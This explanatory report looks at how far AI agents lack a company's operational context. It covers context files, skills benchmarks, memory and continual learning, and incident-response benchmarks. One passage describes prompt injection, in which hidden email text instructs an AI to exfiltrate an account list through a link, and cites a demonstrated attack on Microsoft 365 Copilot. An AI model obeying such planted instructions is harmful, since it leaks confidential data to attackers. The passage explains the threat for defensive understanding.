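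In Khatri's data, the context file for a project called opshin includes a piece of operational context, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt. That fell to 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 with the wiki, and Claude finished about a quarter sooner in both cases. The warning saved time but didn't change whether the code was right. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact.

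Both experiments scored code by whether it passed tests, so their results would not measure any help that context files give agents in meeting a project's standards. METR's maintainers gave failure to meet such standards as one reason for rejecting code.

### Who should write the instructions?

Written context helps much more when it contains something the model doesn't already know. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills" like those in the Yahoo library that Bakal describes. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples, which an agent opens when it needs them. *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

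The gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to models' training data, in which specialist scientific procedures are rarer than programming. If they are right, private knowledge about one company should help even more, because the model has never seen it. SkillsBench doesn't test this, because its skills contain professional know-how that applies across organizations. Its results therefore apply to operational context only by analogy.

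The researchers also had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, sometimes the writing used up effort that the task needed, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. Skills that a model writes from what it has already learned give it no new information, and they may commit it to a mistake.

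For a company with thousands of documents, finding the right instructions is a problem of its own. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, took 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the search for skills gradually more realistic, using a collection of about 34,000 public ones. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
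| No skills | 35.4% |
| The right skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, free to choose which to load | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search over 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| A search over 34,000 skills, without the right ones | 38.4% |

The right skills could add 20 points, but the gain fell to fewer than five when the agent had to find them itself. Much of the loss occurred before the agent had to search. Adding a few irrelevant skills to the right ones, for about five in total, lowered the score by nearly eight points. This is fairly direct evidence that *u* falls as *a* rises, as the earlier example supposed it might. Two weaker models did slightly worse when they searched a collection that lacked the right skills than when they had no skills at all.

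Liu and colleagues also think that SkillsBench makes skills look more useful than they are, since some of its instructions come close to spelling out the solution. For a task about identifying flood days, the skills specify the data service, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting. Li and colleagues say they screened out skills that give away the answer. The two groups seem to disagree about when expert guidance amounts to giving the answer, and real company documents could fall on either side, since a good incident guide may say exactly what to type.

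Self-written skills soon improved. In November, *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their own skills after failed attempts, up to five times. After each failure, another model checked the record of the attempt and marked every instruction as followed, not followed or irrelevant. The agent could then tell a bad instruction from a good one it had ignored. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85 of 207 tasks with no skills, 90 with the first draft and 146 after revision. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by similar amounts.

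Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with its first draft, and 48 at least once when it ran the same draft five more times. Revision brought the total to 59, so it helped beyond the extra attempts, and most of the repaired skills that the researchers retested worked again. But the agent revised each skill on the same task that later counted towards its score, and it could see from an automatic check whether each attempt had passed. The renewals question has no such check, because the person asking doesn't already know that the answer is 96. A company can build checks for a sample of questions, as OpenAI did with its hand-written queries, but somebody has to know the right answers first.

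### What companies report

Interviews with practitioners suggest that most companies are well behind OpenAI and Meta. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. In regular production work, seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 companies had experiments that went further than their production use.

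The researchers attribute this gap partly to "information asymmetry". Company knowledge is stored in separate places, there is more of it than an agent can use at once, and models do poorly with private programming languages and internal terms. One participant called comparisons with human developers unfair because "the agents do not have all the information."

The fixes these companies tried helped only partly. At one company, ordinary RAG worked for direct questions about well-organized documents but failed on questions that spanned requirements, regulations and code. A method that also stores the links between documents did better, but someone had to define in advance what it should cover. Another company built a search index of its code and internal documents, but keeping the index up to date with the code took substantial work.

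Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe another obstacle alongside information asymmetry. Companies often lack an automatic way to confirm that an agent's work does what they intended, so a person has to check it even when the agent has the right information. Participants also pointed out that nobody can keep track of a backlog of 100,000 tickets, so part of the asymmetry affects people too. The sample was small and came from professional networks that favored people who already knew about AI.

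Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found a related pattern in a much larger dataset on how businesses use Claude through its API. Across types of task, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input goes with about 30% more output. Longer outputs tended to come from more complex tasks. Customers pay for every token, which gives them a reason to send only the context a task requires. Anthropic infers that access to information might limit complex uses more than the model's ability does, especially where knowledge is tacit or scattered across the company.

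The inference is plausible, but the data support it only loosely. A long input may be the material to work on, such as a contract to summarize, rather than background knowledge. The analysis compares different tasks, rather than the same task as one company supplies more context. The data also can't include companies that gave up for lack of information, which are the ones the argument is about. The models studied were from mid-2025.

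### Barriers that better models do not remove

A more capable model with the marketing manager's permissions would still count only the 31 renewals those permissions let it see. The company could give the agent its own account with wider access, but then the agent might tell her things she isn't entitled to know. People handle this with discretion, for example by confirming a total without naming the customers, and a company could let an agent do the same if it trusted the agent enough. Connectors have made access technically easier to grant, but the company still has to decide how much authority to give the agent, and it can change that decision in an afternoon.

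Confidentiality rules prevented some companies in the interview study from letting certain data leave their premises, so they ran smaller models on their own machines and accepted weaker results. At another company, the search system ran in the cloud and could reach only documents stored there. As the models that companies can run themselves improve, keeping data on their premises will mean giving up less quality. Confidentiality should then become less of a barrier, even if the rules about the data stay the same.

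Attackers can plant instructions in text that an agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because a model receives its user's request and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text, and has no completely reliable way to tell the user's instructions from those in a document. In the renewals example, a customer could use invisible text in an email to instruct any AI reading it to put the account list into a web link. If the agent can read private data and also send requests outside the organization, the list may leak. In 2025 Aim Security demonstrated an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using an email that nobody had to click on, and Microsoft fixed the flaw.

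Training makes models better at resisting such instructions, so this barrier is shrinking too. But an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once, so companies also limit what an agent may read or where it may send data. Each connector they add gives the agent more context, but also more text that a stranger could have written.

*Vendors' limits.* Companies keep much of their written history in rented software, and the vendor can control how other software reads it. In May 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed its terms to forbid outside applications from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also limited new commercial applications outside its marketplace to one request a minute for conversation histories, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, reading ten million messages would take more than 15 months. Applications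 that a company builds for its own use kept the earlier, much higher limits, which favors companies with the engineers to build their own agent, as OpenAI did.

Slack lets approved applications search messages as questions come up, but an outside product can't easily build a lasting index of those messages and combine it with tickets, code and customer records. Salesforce, which owns Slack, sells its own AI agents and has a commercial reason to limit outside ones, so the restrictions have been tightening. An employee who reads a Slack thread today may remember it next year without breaking any terms, which gives people an advantage over outside agents for as long as the contract restricts them.

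## Can agents remember and learn on the job?

A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, because its weights stay fixed after release and its context window empties when a session ends. Anything an agent learned about a company is lost unless other software saves it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

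### Starting every session afresh

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees models' inability to learn on the job as a main obstacle to using them as employees. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practice, and that raw intelligence matters less. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve. His human editors had improved by noticing what he and the audience liked, but he could only reword a model's prompt. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice.

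Models do learn within a session, as Patel grants. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it to the model, the suggestions are good. By the next session, the model has lost this sense of his style.

Patel (2025) extended the argument six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that it won't be worthwhile to build a training program for every small task in every lab, whereas a new colleague learns the task without one.

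This evidence is one person's experience with 2025 models plus an anecdote, and it mixes context with skill. Knowing how a lab prepares its slides is context, while telling two kinds of cell apart is a trained skill. Nobody disputes that a deployed model's weights stay fixed, but people disagree about whether saved text can make up for that.

### Four ways to carry experience forward

Suppose an agent helps maintain a company's billing system. In March it speeds up a slow database query, and an engineer tells it to restore the slow version, because the fast one locks customers out at the end of the month. In June someone asks for a faster billing page. The agent could still have the engineer's warning in four ways.

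| Method | What goes in | What survives | What disappears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The full record of the work | Every word, until the window fills | Nothing at first, but accuracy falls as the window fills | Processing a long record at every step |
| Summary | The record so far | Main decisions, changes and unfinished work | Details and reasons the summary omits | A little extra writing |
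| Notes | Whatever the agent decides to write down | The notes, on disk | Anything it didn't record or doesn't look up | Writing, searching and correcting |
| Weight changes | Training examples made from the work | Habits, patterns and some facts | Some older abilities, and the source of each fact | Training, and running a separate version of the model |

With a long enough context window, the June agent would have the engineer's exact words. But agents produce very long records. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends the use of saved text, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that does ten tasks a day at about 500,000 tokens each. That agent would fill a million-token window five times a day.

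Long contexts are also expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so an agent that filled a million-token window at each of 100 steps would cost about $800 in input. Providers can greatly reduce this by storing and reusing the results of processing earlier text, but the storage and remaining computation still cost money.

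Summaries save most of that money. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from there, which engineers call compaction. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it. The billing agent could fail in the same way. If its summary included "restored the original query" but left out the lockouts, by June the agent could see the slow query as something to fix.

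A newer technique, Context-Folding, trains the agent to do each subtask in a separate branch and bring back only a short conclusion. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this makes the active context about ten times smaller. The agent must still guess what will matter later.

An agent can save notes for later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends a short set of notes that the agent always loads, and longer documentation that it can search. If half of a million-token context window is free for the short notes, and the agent adds 1,000 tokens for each of ten daily tasks, the space lasts 50 days. It lasts 500 days if the agent adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total. The essay treats 50 days as close to a worst case, since most notes could point to a longer document.

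Writing good notes is harder than storing them. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will react to the note. Some models give notes too much weight. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple in unrelated conversations. In operations, missing a relevant note is more dangerous. A request for a faster billing page doesn't mention lockouts, so the June agent may never search for the note that would stop it.

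Suitable training would change the agent's weights so that it tended to leave such queries alone without looking anything up. But training usually needs many examples, and the engineer gave only one warning. A single sentence in the context window can change what a model does immediately, but it is very little to train on. In June 2026 Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much.

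### Catastrophic forgetting

Training also damages what a model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show it. The numbers here are invented.

The program predicts how many minutes a job will take by adding one weight if the job uses the database and another if it runs at night. At first it is trained only on night-time database jobs, which take 20 minutes, and both weights end up at 10. Its owner then trains it on daytime database jobs, which take 30 minutes. This raises the database weight to 30 but leaves the night weight at 10, because the night weight isn't used in daytime predictions. The program now gets the daytime jobs right, but it predicts 30 + 10 = 40 minutes for the night-time jobs it used to get right.

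The program could have stored both facts with a database weight of 30 and a night weight of −10, which would give 30 minutes by day and 20 by night. Training only on daytime jobs doesn't produce those weights, because it doesn't penalize mistakes about night jobs.

Language models have billions of weights, and many of them contribute to more than one ability, so the same interference can occur on a much larger scale. Mixing old examples with new ones reduces it, but a company that rents a model usually doesn't have the original training data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a popular alternative called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. LoRA works for small adjustments, but not for large changes in skill.

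Google researchers have tried building models whose weights change during use. Their Titans design adds a memory module that adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. A successor, Hope, has several layers that update at different speeds, so that the fast layers can take in new material while the slow ones preserve the old. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in their context. An ordinary model lost the first language after learning the second. A version with three levels of updating memory scored nearly as well as it had when learning only one language.

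These models are small. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, or weights, and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, but the researchers also adapted an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably makes a model "forget a little bit less" and isn't a breakthrough. He pointed out that people still have to prepare the data it learns from, which is much of what an employee does unaided. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously, is more optimistic, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

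Cursor already updates the weights of Composer, the model behind its coding agent, using data from developers' sessions, as often as every five hours. But Cursor's customers share that model, so the updates can improve its general coding ability without teaching it one company's private rules. Engram, a startup, wants to teach models that kind of private knowledge, but the plan described in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* is a goal rather than a test result. Engram would train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as an employee of several years would.

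Private weights would be expensive to run. Providers keep prices down by processing many customers' requests together through one set of weights, which they couldn't do if each customer had a separate version. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that large companies might still pay, since a senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year. The company would probably have to repeat the training and the safety tests whenever it moved to a new model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that tests done before deployment may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterward.

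### Is saved text enough?

Several people have replied to Patel that models don't need continual changes to their weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects that scaling up current systems and giving them more context and better memory will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn.

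Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view when Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Patel gave the example of a video editor who spends six months learning what a channel and its audience need. Amodei replied that broad training and what a model can learn within a million-token context window may already be enough. He said that making the window longer is an engineering problem in running the models and doesn't require a research breakthrough. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he sees human-style learning as an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. Amodei's company sells access to such models, but he also knows more than most outsiders about what they can do with a long context.

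*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the most detailed case that they can. It distinguishes having the right information, which notes and documentation provide, from being more intelligent, which comes from a new model every few months. Each new model inherits its predecessor's notes, then corrects and compresses them. Developers could also train models to write better notes. After a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them to attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well the copy did, with a penalty for longer notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note.

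The essay offers this training method as an untested sketch. Tan and colleagues' results make it more plausible that notes can improve with practice, at least where the agent gets automatic feedback on whether it succeeded.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel that learning on the job matters, but thought that other weaknesses usually limited agents first. When he wrote in 2025, agents couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, which he attributed mainly to agents getting confused and being bad at working as agents. He also suspected that some simple extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had yet turned it into an easy product. He saw the difference between people and models as one of degree, with people judging their own work more reliably and learning more from each attempt.

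Greenblatt's point about other weaknesses probably applies less now. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers during testing to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If confusion stops agents less often, poor memory should cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

Patel answers those who defend saved text as a form of memory by pointing to preferences learned over months. He thinks a written summary of so much experience will be unreliable in fields outside software, which involve less text. He wants an AI editor that, after six months of work, understands his taste and audience as well as a person would, and he gave even odds of that happening by 2032.

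Patel's essay-writing example suggests a partial solution. The model improved after it saw a paragraph he had rewritten, so software could save each original paragraph with its rewrite instead of a description of his style. If each pair takes 400 tokens, 500 pairs take 200,000, or a fifth of a million-token context window. For many people, six months of corrections would fit. The pairs would preserve more than a summary does, but they would leave out the flaws Patel let pass and anything an editor learned from watching which videos lost viewers. A connector could supply the missing audience data.

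### What a 2026 benchmark found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience. It has six tasks, each a series of problems that share some hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. The database has the kind of quirks that a company's own staff would know. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and a column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified. Halfway through, a migration changes table names and data formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

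The researchers ran each system with its memory intact, and again with its memory wiped after every problem. They divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A system that scored 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, would have gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. That is about what the best system achieved. These are the average gains for the two models they tested most widely:

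| How the agent kept its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Coding agent that compacts its history (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Notepad that the model keeps for itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | not listed |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | not listed |

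Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports the slightly weaker claim that more elaborate memory clearly didn't help much. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history on gain, though its overall score was lower, and the margins of error are wide. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the table omits, the notepad did a little better than the full history, again within the margin of error. ACE cost about $63 a run, compared with $18 for keeping the full history.

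The gains varied by task. Sonnet with its full history clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals. In the database task, memory mostly prevented complete failures. In the software task, where an agent could learn the layout of a codebase, memory made almost no difference. That result is discouraging for agents' prospects of acquiring operational context, because the software task is the closest to what METR's maintainers knew about their own repository.

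Agents also had trouble giving up old beliefs. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, who led the project, described an agent forecasting sales of bed frames. It guessed too high, then too low, and then went back to its first guess instead of trying a number in between. Asawa suspects that written memory can make this worse, because a model may treat a conclusion it has written down as settled. Still, with Sonnet, the notepad was the best method for carrying knowledge into a changed version of a task, although it adapted less well afterwards.

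The scale for gains runs to the maximum score, not to a human's, so a 25% gain doesn't mean that agents learn a quarter as well as people. The tasks are also much shorter than a job. The longest has 90 problems, and agents receive feedback as they go, which employees often don't. All the models came out by April 2026, so newer ones may do better. Some scores have also changed. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives Claude Opus 4.7 an overall score of 18.3%, while the paper reports 10.2%.

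The paper tested no systems that update their weights, and Asawa, who led the research, doubts that many current ones could learn well enough for realistic tasks. He expects context and notes to keep improving for a year or two, but believes that weight changes will matter more in the long run and that developers may have to train models from scratch to learn continuously. The best measurements support Lambert's view for now, though Asawa expects something closer to Patel's to prove right.

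### What each method can hold

Memory is an unreliable source for a system's current state. A note that a deployment is in progress may be wrong within the hour, and training a model on that note would preserve the mistake for longer. An agent has to check the system again, as Grigorev's agent should have done before it ran its last command.

Notes work much better for organizational history, because past events don't change. The agent needs a record of the lockouts that followed the fast query and a way to come across it at the right moment. A comment beside the query would work better than a note in a separate folder, because any agent that edited the query would see it. Companies can also keep full transcripts on disk, so an agent can search them when a summary has left out the reason for a decision.

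Infrastructure changes more often than history and less often than live state. Notes can describe how systems depend on each other, as long as somebody or something updates them after each migration. A model's weights might hold what rarely changes, such as naming conventions or a private programming language, and they seem the most promising place for habits and taste. They are a bad place for confidential facts, because a model trained on every account might repeat something the marketing manager isn't allowed to see, whereas a search tool can enforce her permissions on each request. Reliably removing a fact from weights is also much harder than deleting it from a file.

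### Sharing what one copy learns

A new engineer has to discover the billing rule or hear it from a colleague, but agents can all read the same notes. A correction given to one agent in the morning can reach every other agent in the company by lunchtime. OpenAI's data agent already works roughly like this when employees save corrections for general use. If 50 agents each learn one useful fact a week, each can use all 50 facts, whereas 50 engineers would have to spend time telling each other what they had learned.

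Patel imagines this happening across the whole economy. Once agents can learn on the job, copies doing different work could merge what they learn, which no group of people can do. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him that agents might bring their experience back to a central model that trains on all of it. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the millionth agent doing consultancy work is unlikely to see much that the others missed.

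Sharing on that scale helps less with operational context. One bank's billing rules are confidential and would be little use to another bank anyway. Agents could share general skills across companies, such as how to investigate an unfamiliar billing system, which would help them learn each new one faster. Within a single company, the benefit of sharing should also shrink as agents learn more of its systems, but it won't disappear while those systems keep changing.

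Sharing spreads mistakes just as quickly. An engineer who misremembers the billing rule misleads a few colleagues, but a wrong note in a shared folder can mislead every agent that loads it. A company can limit the damage by recording who or what added each note, when, and on what evidence, and by having someone check the notes that could cause an outage if they were wrong.

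## Can agents tell what state a live system is in?

Live state changes too fast for notes to stay current, as happened on the evening of Grigorev's accident. Records of it disagree because a configuration file shows what engineers intended, the cloud account shows what exists, and a supplier's status page shows the problems the supplier has noticed and chosen to disclose. Acting on a live system also changes its state. Restarting a server may fix a fault, hide it briefly, or destroy the evidence of its cause.

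### One outage, from alert to repair

In March 2017, engineers from several companies met researchers from Ohio State University to compare outages. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, describes an outage in a service that hundreds of teams at one company used to build and test their code.

The incident began with an alert that many build machines could not handle jobs. The team found a few dead machines and deleted them, which didn't help. They then killed every running machine and restarted the service. It looked healthy until users complained that builds weren't restarting, and the team saw a fast-growing queue of restart requests. Another restart seemed to solve that, but soon the original alert fired again.

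The team only then noticed errors from RabbitMQ, the server that passes messages between parts of the build service. An outside provider hosted it and had had a capacity problem in the same data center. The provider's console showed the message server as healthy, and the provider assured the team that it was not at fault. The team moved to a new message server anyway. They normally made such changes through the build service, which was down, so they used a fallback they had prepared. Once the backlog cleared, builds ran as usual.

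Each step called for a different piece of operational context:

| Step | What the team had to know |
|---|---|
| Reading the alert | What usually sets it off, and how often it is a false alarm |
| First repairs | Whether anyone else was changing the same machines |
| Diagnosis | That builds depend on the message server, and that its provider had just had an incident |
| Weighing the evidence | How far to trust the provider's console |
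| Repair | That their usual tool for the change was part of what had broken |
| Checking | That a backlog had to clear before the measurements meant much |

An agent with the right connectors could have looked up the dependency and perhaps the provider's incident. It would have had more trouble knowing not to trust the console, since companies rarely write down which suppliers' dashboards are unreliable. The restarts would have been misleading for anyone, because each one helped for a while, which made a wrong explanation look right.

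### From recorded failures to running systems

Researchers first tested models on recordings of failures. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry (the measurements, logs and request records that running software produces). The model must name the root cause and gets credit only if every part of its answer is right. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.34% of the cases and GPT-4o solved 8.96%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists only one score, 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

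Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on snapshots of 59 incidents in applications that run on Kubernetes, software for managing programs across many machines. The agent searches the alerts, logs and a map of how services connect, then lists the components that caused the incident. It scores zero if it misses any cause, and loses marks for each component it wrongly names. If an incident has two causes and the agent lists both plus one wrong component, it scores two thirds.

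In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps of any model but isn't in the top three. Longer investigations don't reliably help either. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps.

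A recording can't show whether a repair would have worked, so two 2025 benchmarks, AIOpsLab and the original ITBench, let agents change a running system. AIOpsLab passed a repair if every service was up afterwards, and ITBench passed it if the alert cleared. Both tests were too easy to pass. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting components in a loop, without fixing anything. Stratus, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83% of the 34 problems that *SREGym* reused from the two benchmarks.

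The 2026 benchmarks are harder. Clark and colleagues add failures that start in the hardware, as well as unrelated, harmless disturbances. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, and the agent has to work out from the alerts that something is wrong. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic running after each repair and restarts the affected service to test whether the repair lasts.

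| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym (90 problems) | A correct diagnosis and a healthy system | 61%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon (about 60 faults per run) | Equal credit for grouping the alerts, finding the cause, and repairing it in time | 41.3 out of 100, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 |
| Incident-Arena (20 problems) | The service recovers, the repair lasts, and the agent changes nothing off limits | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra |

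The agent that scored 61% on SREGym without the added disturbances scored 54% with them. On Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54% across all its reasoning settings, close to GPT-6 Astra's 59%.

The SRE-Marathon score is low mostly because the methods rarely repaired faults. None repaired more than 2.4% of them while they were active. The method that reached 2.4%, and came second overall, was a fixed set of rules with no language model. When four of the other methods used Kimi K2.5, users had a quarter to a half more slow or failed requests than when nobody intervened, but the same four reduced such requests when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

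However, the test is harsh. Tian and colleagues spent less than $8 per run on cheaper models, and each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not anyone had fixed it. Sixty faults an hour would probably be too many for a human team as well. A simple agent that faced only five faults diagnosed and repaired 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full test, although other conditions also differed.

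Comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite one, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The difference is probably due mostly to skill rather than operational context, because the administrators were presumably new to the test databases too. The other benchmarks don't measure the value of operational context either, because their test systems have no long history and nobody is halfway through migrating them.

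### Claude in Anthropic's own incidents

Alex Palcuie is one of the engineers who keep Claude running at Anthropic. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he said that he now turns to Claude before his own dashboards. He also said that it can't replace the engineers on call and that his team was still hiring. He calls Claude "superhuman" at observing a system but doesn't trust it to work out what the observations mean. His distinction roughly matches the one between the first two of Endsley's levels, perceiving and understanding.

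Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail. Claude traced the errors to image-processing code within seconds. It opened some of the failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each. About 200 accounts were sending them, all since that evening. It also found some 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same pattern of email address, most of which had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors, because this was fraud. He says he would have passed the errors on as an ordinary bug and not called in the account abuse team.

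Claude could find facts about the live system for itself with the help of two guides to the infrastructure. Palcuie had written it one on the path a request takes through Anthropic's servers, and the company maintains another on its data warehouse.

Palcuie's counterexample is a recurring outage. Claude's servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed. When they lose the cache, they have to process that text again, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside. On the graphs, errors appear and requests roughly double at the same moment. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has surged and that Anthropic needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He says that a line in its context file fixes this one case, but that Claude still mistakes correlation for cause in the other 99 cases.

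The cache mistake is a gap in context, because supplying the missing fact in one line, with nothing else changed, corrects it. Palcuie expects a new colleague to make the same mistake, and he avoids it himself because he has seen the outage so often. After a few such outages, a good engineer becomes warier of every graph on which two lines rise together. Palcuie's main complaint is that he hasn't seen Claude do this. His evidence is his own experience with the models of early 2026.

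Another team at Anthropic has given Claude a larger role, as the first responder when the systems for building and testing code fail. The company's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes a night when a colleague reported that about 44 tests weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that changes how software behaves without a new release. It said the flag was safe to turn off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

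Malhotra's setup gives the agent much of what the 2017 team had to know. The agent watches the Slack channels where colleagues announce configuration changes, follows written rules about which alerts can wait until morning, and starts each investigation by reading a log of past incidents that it maintains itself. One entry, "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did," corrects Malhotra, who had trusted a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

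The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Malhotra says this analysis is sometimes wrong but doesn't report how often. Engineers can steer the investigation, and they review and merge the fixes the agent proposes. Anthropic sells the product he describes. Still, the agent does real on-call work on systems whose history and current changes it can look up.

### No engineer sees the whole system either

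These accounts compare agents with an engineer who knows the system, but people who study outages doubt that anyone knows a large system that well. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that complex systems always contain several hidden flaws, which change as technology and working practices change. The systems keep running while partly broken because they have spare capacity and people work around the problems. An accident happens only when several flaws combine, so Cook thinks it is a mistake to look for a single root cause.

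SNAFUcatchers cite what they call Woods' theorem, that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. They add that engineers never see running software directly, so they read text and graphs on a screen and infer the rest from a mental model that is incomplete and soon out of date.

Two more of their cases show how much experienced teams can miss. In one, an engineer changed an installation recipe to set up a single test server. An automatic updater applied the change to several hundred machines, and the new version of their web server software would not start. The site stayed up because the updater was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. The monitoring tools depended on the same software, so the team lost some of those too. In the other, even the simplest commands took minutes because a program that recorded every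 command for auditors was waiting for a jammed logging system. The team didn't consider that possibility until late in the outage.

An agent could have checked the software version on every machine within minutes and noticed the few that differed. It doesn't get bored reading 4,000 lines of logs, and several copies can follow different leads at once. No person has a complete and current picture of the system, so that can't be the human advantage, and agents can gather the pieces faster than people can.

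But an agent with access to every log may not read them all. Half an hour of telemetry in OpenRCA comes to about two gigabytes, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), which is far more than a context window can hold. The agent has to choose what to extract, and the one in that study often left files unopened and settled on the first anomaly it found. This habit looks especially dangerous if, as Cook argues, a system is always partly broken, because a search will then nearly always find a fault, which may have nothing to do with the outage.

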